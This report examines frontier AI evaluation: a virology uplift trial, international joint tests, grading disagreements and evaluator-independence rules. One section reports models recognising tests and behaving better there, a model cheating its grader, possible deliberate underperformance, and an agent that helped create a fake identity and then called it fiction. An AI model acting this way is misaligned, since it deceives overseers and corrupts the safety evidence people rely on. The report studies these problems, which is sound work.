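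The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols or technical help, on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials for safety. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

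The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, so the trial gave no sign that the models helped people complete the three tasks.

A developer could fairly cite that result as evidence that its models did not let novices make viruses, but other results in the same paper could worry a biosecurity official. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and in cell culture they succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for people without them. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided four of the tasks. A statistical model pooling all five tasks estimated that language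 models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

The trial's size would give the official another reason not to be reassured by the main result. The researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which required about 75 people in each group. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to have the 90% chance they wanted of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

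The trial is better at ruling out large effects. The top of the pooled interval is 2.62, so a tenfold improvement on a typical task is very unlikely for the models and participants tested. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst case. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more skilled users might have got more out of the models.

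### What preregistration settles

The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants began, so no one can present the cell-culture result as the main finding. Among participants who attended enough sessions, that result was statistically significant (P = 0.025). But it was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several at once. The simplest correction would have required a P value below 0.0125.

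After preregistering the trial, the researchers changed their statistical test because so few people completed the sequence, and lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to match what their own staff could produce. They made both changes before learning which group each participant was in, so they could not have used them to favour one group. This safeguard does not apply to the pooled estimate of 1.42, because they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which supports the result somewhat, but another trial would need to confirm it.

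Preregistration also does not by itself determine how much uplift is too much. A plan could have included a threshold and a rule for results too uncertain to place above or below it. Without a threshold, the developer and the official can accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether to release a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, funded the study together with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues, who have published their analysis code, report that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at several developers also helped with the design and operations.

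The trial also allows a rough comparison with a developer's own test. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on written plans. Hong's participants could use Opus 4 and rival models, and their improvement on laboratory tasks was closer to 1.4 times. The plausible ranges overlap, so the results do not contradict each other, but the developer's estimate was more alarming. The estimates probably differ because Anthropic tested written plans and Hong tested laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos demonstrate physical technique.

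### When institutes test together

One direct way to check agreement would be to have several evaluators test the same model and compare their answers. The International Network's joint testing exercises come closest to this, though they were designed for a slightly different purpose. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes an early exercise that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates its results to July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

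Half of the third exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Staff from the participating institutes then graded the agents' behaviour in languages they knew, and two other models graded the same runs.

The human and automated grades often differed. The better automated judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The two agents' average pass rates under human grading were about 46% and 23%, so the disagreement rate was often as large as the difference between the agents' pass rates. Many of these disagreements would not cancel out in an average, because the automated judges usually erred on the lenient side. For example, if an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for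 having partly complied, while some automated judges passed it because it had not finished.

Human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether it is acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some gave unclear cases a pass or a fail anyway, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Better software would not resolve this, because the graders first need to agree on what counts as harm. Seah and colleagues recommend settling the criteria for ambiguous tasks before grading begins. The Singaporean and Korean institutes have since run a smaller joint test of data leaks, and they list differing opinions about a task and its context as one reason human and automated grades may differ (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

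Differences between evaluators' results will probably grow as tests become more realistic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR has begun to add tasks that no computer can grade. In one of them, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research and harder to cheat on by reading a hidden answer, but another laboratory's staff might have scored the same designs more leniently or more strictly.

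### Tokens, attempts and settings

The other half of the exercise was about hacking, where a computer can check the answer. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then divided the work of varying one setting at a time. The United States did not take part, but its CAISI had written the version of Cybench that they used.

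Several settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but did not affect the other's. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, so an institute that used only Intercode would have judged both models much more capable than one that used only Cybench.

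The token results suggest that evaluators should not set one budget for every test. It is safer to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it did hardly any better when the institutes doubled the budget to 5 million, because it had been spending the tokens on approaches that led nowhere. Both models stopped improving before 1 million. In the British cyber exercise that OpenAI's playbook cites, performance was still rising at 100 million, so a fixed budget of 5 million would have badly understated what that later model could do.

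The number of attempts created another gap. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the second model did so on 39 tasks. Two evaluators with identical logs could therefore publish very different scores if one averaged the attempts and the other reported pass@10.

These findings show which choices can make results diverge, but not how far the three institutes' results would have diverged if each had designed its own test, because the institutes agreed on the design first and shared the code. Real evaluations have less in common. Evaluators may receive different versions of a model, with or without its safeguards, and have different amounts of time to learn how to use it. In NPR's report, Anka Reuel of Stanford University calls the situation "a mess" and says that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variance.

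In a more encouraging recent case, two teams reached similar estimates of how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), which overseers often read to monitor a model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and AISI had estimated 30 minutes. AISI used only mathematics and the other team used a broader set of tasks, so they did not simply repeat each other's mistakes. But Astra was close to the top of the broader set, and that team's full range ran from 8 minutes to an hour, which is wide enough for the two estimates to agree quite easily.

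### When the model recognises the test

Agreement between evaluators is useful because their separate errors tend to cancel out. But it cannot correct an error they all share, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may cause such an error.

Suppose a model would take some harmful action in 20% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. An evaluator would see the harmful action in about 2% of runs. Ten evaluators working separately would each see about 2% too, and their agreement would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

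This problem had already appeared in the joint exercise, where agents sometimes seemed to know that their surroundings were simulated. One agent, told to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number, complied and then described its work as an exercise with a fictional character. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English alone. Some of the simulated tools were crude, and more realistic ones might have reduced the number.

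Newer models show more awareness that they are being tested. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

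Awareness of being tested can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. In a capability test, a model that reasons about the grader may find a way to fool it and score too high, as Sol could have if METR had not caught the cheating. A model could also score too low on purpose to avoid restrictions, although GPT-5.5 did not appear to do so in Apollo's experiment. Awareness is currently a greater problem for propensity tests, because it makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

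METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If the next model misbehaves much less, OpenAI could have fixed the problem, or the model could have learned to hide it. METR thinks these cannot be told apart with a traditional test before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI reached a similar view about its own evidence, adding six days after it published Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

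The tests still have some value despite both points. Alex Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Evaluators can agree with him and still give less weight to their matching results when every result comes from a setting the model could recognise as a test.

### No standard, or one still forming

A sceptic could take these disagreements as proof that evaluators have no common standard. The same model can be given a time horizon of 11 hours or 270 hours, the same trial can reassure a developer and alarm an official, and graders cannot agree on whether an agent did anything wrong. On this view, a profession with a real standard would have settled at least some of these questions before testing began.

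The opposite view is that open disagreement is usual in young sciences and is how they arrive at common methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) allows that some open problems are "productive disagreements". It also separates problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus from those where a consensus exists but people fail to apply it. METR's difficulty with Sol was of the first kind, because there is no agreed way to score cheating. Vague grading criteria are closer to the second, because most evaluators already accept that a rubric should be clear.

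The way evaluators handled their disagreements supports the more hopeful view. According to AISI, the Network's members agree that evaluators should report uncertainty and explain their choices well enough for others to repeat the work. METR gave all three numbers for Sol, and it publishes its analysis code and data on time horizons. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Hong's team reported a disappointing main result first and explained why the trial was too small. These practices required some agreement about what an honest evaluator must disclose, though not about the answer itself.

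Evaluators increasingly share a standard for reporting a disputed result, but they have no standard for acting on one. Disclosure is enough in a science that can wait for the next experiment, but a developer has to decide now whether to release a model. When several numbers are defensible, it can choose the one that suits it. A company keen to release Sol could have cited 11 hours, and a critic who wanted to stop the release could have cited 270.

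An evaluator could narrow that gap by stating in advance how it will score cheating and what it will conclude if other ways of scoring it put the result on the other side of a threshold. METR already had a rule for scoring cheating when it tested Sol, but it declined to rely on the result after seeing how much the scoring affected it. A fuller rule would therefore also need to specify when to abandon the measurement and which evidence can replace it.

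## The evaluators' own association and its rules on independence

METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nothing in the Network's guide would have stopped it from publishing only the lowest. In older professions, a practitioners' association usually writes rules for such cases and disciplines members who break them. AI evaluators have had an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, since late 2025. Its rules mostly cover the terms on which evaluators work and what they should disclose about those terms.

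Transluce, the nonprofit examining OpenAI's alignment tests, founded and chairs the Forum, according to *Governance*, its page on policy work. The chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and a former acting director of the US government's CAISI. NPR calls the Forum an industry group. The invitation to the Forum's public launch in San Diego, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a network of independent organisations "working in the public interest". The invitation lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND, the University of Illinois and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

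Many of the same people have written the field's main documents. Brundage was the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and his co-authors included Stosz, three people from METR and two from Apollo Research. Brundage, Stosz and staff from METR and SecureBio later signed the Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators. This overlap helps a small field agree quickly, but it also makes agreement among the documents weak evidence that the wider field accepts their recommendations.

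Evaluators also share software. In November 2024, Apollo Research adopted Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, and promised to contribute features to it. The institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* uses Inspect to check the quality of new tests. A contributor must submit an Inspect log showing that either a person or a leading model can complete at least one task, or one in each category if the test has several. The contributor must also run the test on a leading model and search the logs for broken tools and similar faults. These checks matter for dangerous capabilities because a model that fails an impossible task looks safe. They cover only the test itself, so an evaluator could still draw a poor conclusion from its results.

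Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes a workshop held in October 2024, before the Forum existed. The researcher Deb Raji complained there that AI auditors had little protection from retaliation, that audits and certification lacked standard procedures, and that audited companies were seldom held to account. The Forum's letter took up the complaint about retaliation almost two years later.

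### What a profession has

An accountant normally has to pass examinations and obtain a licence before signing an audit opinion, and a professional body or regulator can revoke that licence. AI evaluators have no comparable system of admission or discipline, and no inspectors review their finished work. Anyone can start an evaluation organisation, and if a developer gives it access, it can publish a report.

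*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends building most of what is missing. Its proposals include an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It also asks companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. These assessments could start soonest, because they need only funding and reviewers willing to criticise their colleagues' reports.

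California has begun to deal with admission by law. In September 2026 the governor signed a law creating a registry of evaluators and another setting standards for the organisations that would employ them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Peers would still have to judge the quality of the evaluators' work, because a registry only records who does it.

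Without these institutions, an evaluator that breaks the Forum's rules mainly risks its reputation. That risk could be a deterrent in such a small field, but only if somebody notices the violation and colleagues, who may have written papers with the offender, are willing to complain in public.

### The rules of AEF-1

The Forum's main rules are in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce dates it to December 4, 2025, and describes it as a standard and checklist. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1's three subjects as independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a separate standard for what developers should disclose about their own chemical and biological tests.

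SecureBio, a member of the Forum that helped develop AEF-1, has explained how it meets the requirements under five heads.

An evaluator should have enough access and resources to do the job. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received. If its access was too limited to assess something, it says so in its public report.

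**Conflicts of interest.** Under section 2.2, the system provider (the developer whose model is being evaluated) must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. Its detailed provisions cover cases such as a competitor owning shares in the evaluator, or staff who also work for a developer. SecureBio accepts money to cover its costs in some engagements and no money in others, and it discloses which applies. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

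Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing. SecureBio lets developers check its reports for confidential business information before publication.

Evaluators should be transparent enough about their methods and results for a reader to interpret the findings. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the results. It also reports how long it had the model and how any limited access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

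Evaluators may withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property. Under SecureBio's version of this rule, a developer has no authority to remove results for being unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

AEF-1 prohibits control by the developer under evaluation, but for most other conflicts it relies on disclosure. An evaluator can therefore disclose a serious conflict, complete the checklist accurately and still carry out the evaluation. AEF-1 takes the same approach to the time allowed for testing. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, which let readers discount the result but did not give SecureBio the 20 days envisaged in AEF-1.

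The word "minimum" in the title may therefore mislead readers, because an evaluator can apparently accept less time than AEF-1 considers necessary as long as it discloses the shortfall. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since developers might release more models with no outside testing if evaluators refused every job with poor access, and a short test with honest caveats can still find something. But a developer has less reason to offer 20 days if it knows that evaluators will accept four.

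The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), gives three examples of early adoption: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio's principles. All three organisations had helped to create AEF-1 or the Forum itself. They deserve credit for following their own rules, but adoption by an evaluator that had no part in the drafting would be better evidence that the field accepts the rules.

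Some evaluators have stricter rules of their own. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published eight days before AEF-1, excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. This protects the result better than disclosure does, and the rule is easy to follow as long as enough staff have no such interest.

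SecureBio's additional practices address a different threat, which is that a developer might learn what is on the test. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. It doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores so that they can't work out which tasks a model failed and train it on them. Developers may accept such secrecy more easily as the technology for it improves. MINT Lab describes a method of secure computation that took just over a minute to run on a confidential biosecurity benchmark. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of their own arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

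### The letter of September 18

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, publicly supported placing outside evaluators inside developers. The Forum published its letter six days after Altman's pledge, while the companies were still working out what they had promised. Its page listed more than 100 signatories, and Transluce and Jefferson Public Radio later reported more than 200. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

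The signatories set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. Any redaction should be limited in time and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
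4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or for reasonable choices of method. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Under the first condition, an embedded evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings. The letter's ban on ownership covers frontier companies in general, whereas AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under evaluation. For example, an OpenAI subsidiary could not evaluate Anthropic under the letter.

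The ban covers only "other" commercial business, so a developer can pay for the evaluation itself, but the evaluator cannot also depend on the developer for different work. If an evaluator charged a developer $500,000 for an assessment and also sold it monitoring software for $5 million a year, it would risk losing the larger contract by upsetting the developer, even if the assessment fee did not depend on the findings. Apollo, which became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 and offers a monitoring product called Watcher, would have to consider this rule if a frontier developer became a large customer. So would any consultancy that sells other services to the companies it evaluates.

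The signatories do not specify how much business is "significant", so two evaluators with the same contracts could reach different conclusions. It is also unclear when a company with a minority stake "owns" an evaluator. Limits on the share of revenue from any one developer and on shareholdings would make both rules much easier to check.

The ban on contingent payment has a similar weakness. It clearly covers a bonus for a favourable report, and "other reward" seems broad enough to include a promised contract. But a developer that always rehires agreeable evaluators does not need to promise them anything, so an outsider who read every contract would find no term making payment depend on the findings.

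The letter also does not bind the signatories' employers, because everyone signed in a personal capacity. Most of the conditions are requests to developers, and only developers can grant the access or waive the right to sue. The signatories acknowledge that conditions like these still need to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". They see embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

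### Claims, levels and the developers' position

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) came out twelve days after the letter and covers only the risk that a model might covertly work against its developer. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific safety claims, such as a developer's claim that training did not reward a model for subverting its overseers. The evaluator would examine the training data and records, try to verify or disprove the claim, and publish the result.

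Testing specific claims is a useful addition to the rules on independence, because a developer can hire a fully independent evaluator and give it only a vague question, such as whether a model is "safe". A specific claim can turn out to be false, which leaves the developer less room to reinterpret the finding. However, a developer might choose only claims it expects to be confirmed. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this risk by letting auditors define their own measures and criteria. Apollo also reduces it by specifying four claims that every developer's safety case on scheming must make.

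Apollo presents its principles as a minimal starting point. It warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Neither AEF-1 nor the letter would fully solve the last problem, because a developer could still ignore a published warning from an evaluator with perfect access and complete editorial control.

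The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* address what readers can infer from an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best practice that existed in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company.
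- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At level 4, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An evaluator can meet every condition on the AEF-1 checklist for a narrow test, yet readers may take the report as a judgement on the whole company. The levels would help with this problem, because readers would know from a level 1 label that the auditor had to take some of the company's statements on trust.

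*Frontier AI Auditing* is also stricter about independence than AEF-1. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. It would also impose cooling-off periods on people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. The paper notes that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every proposal, so the Forum's chair may not support all of these rules.

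Developers accept outside assessment in principle. Many signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which included support for third-party evaluation (Tech Policy Press, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*). Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote in a 2025 report that outside assessments "complement and support" the developers' own. An assessor may confirm that a developer ran its tests properly and drew sound conclusions, or use independent methods to see whether the result holds. Developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful evidence.

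OpenAI published its principles for third-party assessments in September 2026, after the company leaders had endorsed embedded evaluation. The terms of its first agreements, in November, show its position most clearly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes and criticises those terms. The table compares the evaluators' demands with the developers' positions.

| Issue | Evaluators | Developers | Agreement |
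|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | The Forum's letter calls on every frontier developer to embed several evaluators | Six companies pledged in September to work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Yes, in principle |
| Purpose | Apollo would test safety claims, and the letter adds company practices and serious incidents | The Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders to support developers' own assessments | On checking developers' conclusions |
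| Timing and depth | The letter wants evaluators inside the company, with access to training as well as deployment | The Frontier Model Forum has developers engage assessors when the evidence is likely to be useful | Little |
| Access | The letter and Apollo want access equivalent to employees' | OpenAI gives access to some of its researchers' resources, depending on the evaluation | Partial |
| Redaction | The letter allows time-limited redaction for a short list of reasons | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Mostly |
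| Information from staff | The letter wants candid one-to-one conversations | OpenAI must attest to what its staff tell Apollo, or Apollo must establish it independently, before Apollo can publish it | On talking to staff, less on publishing what they say |

The two sides agree most on principles that developers can easily accept. Few companies, for example, would publicly claim a right to delete a finding because it was embarrassing. The two sides differ more over who decides how much an evaluator sees, and when. Zvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but judged that its terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

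### Gaps in the conflict rules

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 came from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman in December 2026. He had already published a post on the financial and personal ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry, and people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published a second post accusing the Forum of presenting evaluations that the industry has captured as independent.

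In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts about 19 pages and 39 references in the Forum's rules. Nearly all the references are specific to AI, and around a third are to the rules' authors' own work. He contrasts this with the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which takes about a page. Medicine developed its policies after companies had influenced the results of studies, and he thinks the Forum could have copied much of what it needed from them.

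His first objection concerns the AEF-1 checklist's question about whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can one who recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer from the developer. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist recorded "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

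The objection is correct about the question, but section 2.4 also imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which would naturally cover talks about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for the METR case is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist did not prompt it to disclose this obvious conflict. In another of his examples, METR did not make up for the checklist's gap. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left that company, but the checklist did not mention his former job.

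A rule with a time limit would fix this. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. In a field this small, such a rule would apply to many people. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, so until the summer of 2026 METR would have had to disclose her old job in any evaluation of OpenAI that she worked on. That seems a small burden. Barring everyone who recently worked at a developer would be a much larger one, because few people outside the companies know their systems well.

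Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 prohibits financial control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator of Anthropic, the evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's shares but would not breach that section. A competitor's influence could do as much damage as the developer's own, by making the model look more dangerous than it is.

His example is Goodfire, which agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The case shows how the gap could matter, but not that anyone exploited it. The Forum's letter mostly closes the gap by barring ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it might still permit a small shareholding. Evaluators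 could also copy the American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

The objection about personal ties extends beyond spouses and dependants to other relatives, friends and colleagues. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares when he left, and now evaluates it. No specific prompt on the checklist would cover this case. The general duty to disclose probably should, but it leaves the evaluator to decide whether his sister's financial interest is a relevant conflict, and the conflict itself makes that judgement unreliable. A question about close relatives' interests would add one line to the checklist. Ties to friends and colleagues are harder to address, because almost everyone in the field has some at a developer.

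In the same example, the siblings' father invests in the AI company and his charity funds the evaluator. The donor is neither the developer nor a competitor, so the rule against developer control would not apply. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 leaves such stakes undisclosed. An evaluator might still disclose such a stake under the general duty, but readers cannot count on that because the checklist has no specific question about donors.

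Evaluators' dependence on developers for future access is the hardest problem to fix, because disclosure does little about it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if nobody mentions the next invitation. Nearly every third-party evaluator is in this position, so declaring it would not help readers distinguish one report from another. The letter's protection against retaliation comes closest to a remedy, but its specific safeguards concern lawsuits and funding, not a developer's decision to choose someone else next time. Guaranteed access for a fixed term would help, because the evaluator could publish a critical report early in the term without losing access for the rest of it.

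Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 includes too few specific questions, and most of the omissions would be easy to fix. His examples do not fully support his claim of capture. They show that conflicts of interest existed and that the forms could fail to reveal them, but not that any evaluator changed a result.

### What the accountants already have

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Shea Brown (2026) makes a related complaint about AI assurance in general. He argues that people in AI are wasting effort by rewriting rules on independence and reporting that accountants settled long ago. Brown's company, BABL AI, certifies AI auditors, which gives him a professional interest in this view, but he recommends ISAE 3000, a standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for engagements on matters other than historical financial information.

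ISAE 3000 separates five roles that AI evaluations often blur. The responsible party owns what is being examined, and the measurer measures it against stated criteria. The engaging party commissions the work, the practitioner gives an independent conclusion, and the intended users rely on it. In the Opus 4 bioweapons trial, Anthropic was both the responsible party and the main measurer. Deloitte graded the plans, which is part of measurement. Nobody acted as the practitioner by examining the evidence and giving an independent conclusion on whether the model was below the threshold.

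The practitioner can offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion, for example that a developer's claim is fairly stated. Limited assurance leads to a negatively worded one, that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest the claim was materially wrong. Limited assurance could mislead readers of a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an evaluator who spent a few days with a poorly elicited model might honestly have noticed nothing.

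Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw if the law allows it. This is stricter than requiring the practitioner only to disclose the shortage. If this rule had applied to SecureBio's four days with Astra, SecureBio would have had to decide whether it could reach a conclusion, and readers would have seen that decision in the conclusion.

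The European Union has already tried this approach in its Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, who supported that choice, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few established criteria and each firm had to develop its own.

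Brown accepts that AI has the same problem. ISAE 3000 requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but does not supply them. Auditors also lack guidance on systems whose outputs vary from run to run, including how many runs are enough. Few people are both trained in assurance and able to test a model. These are the larger problems for dangerous capabilities, because an accountant could follow every rule on independence and still not know whether to count Sol's cheating as failure.

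The existing standard also could not replace AEF-1 entirely. For example, it has no rule on access to a model without safeguards or on withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. And much of its authority comes from the bodies that license accountants and inspect their firms, so an evaluator that adopted only the text would gain clearer rules but have no one to enforce them.

Evaluators and accountants could instead divide the work. METR or SecureBio would measure the model, and a licensed firm would examine the evidence and give the opinion. The firm would need enough technical skill to challenge the measurement, and the developer would have to make a claim precise enough to check. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is still worded too loosely to check.

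## Who pays evaluators and whether payment changes findings

Companies normally pay the accountants who audit them. AEF-1 and the Forum's letter allow the same practice for AI evaluators, as long as the developer does not control the evaluator's finances or make its pay depend on the findings. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether such payments change what AI evaluators report, and it is hard to find out who pays them.

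The best count of who runs and funds evaluations comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning. It traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations in-house, or about 353, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside organisations recur in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

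The researchers also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds the outside evaluations, and that this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. A test of this kind compares the real pattern with many random ones. Suppose ten funders made 40 grants. One common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the funders' shares. If each grant were assigned to a funder at random, the measure would average about 0.12. If three funders made ten grants each and the other seven split the remaining ten, it would be about 0.20, which random assignment would almost never produce.

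More shared funding than a lottery would produce is unsurprising, because large foundations make more grants than small ones and a young field tends to have few backers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether funders influence evaluators. It is more useful for judging agreement between evaluators. If four of them depend on the same donor, they may share that donor's blind spots, and losing the donor would weaken all four.

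The 68% figure describes only the evidence that developers present to the public, so the true share of testing that they do themselves could be higher or lower. Developers decide which evaluations to cite, so the mapping misses any result that a developer left out of its card, along with work that outsiders published on their own, such as Gray Swan's public comparisons. The mapping also presumably gives a quick question set the same weight as an uplift study that took months.

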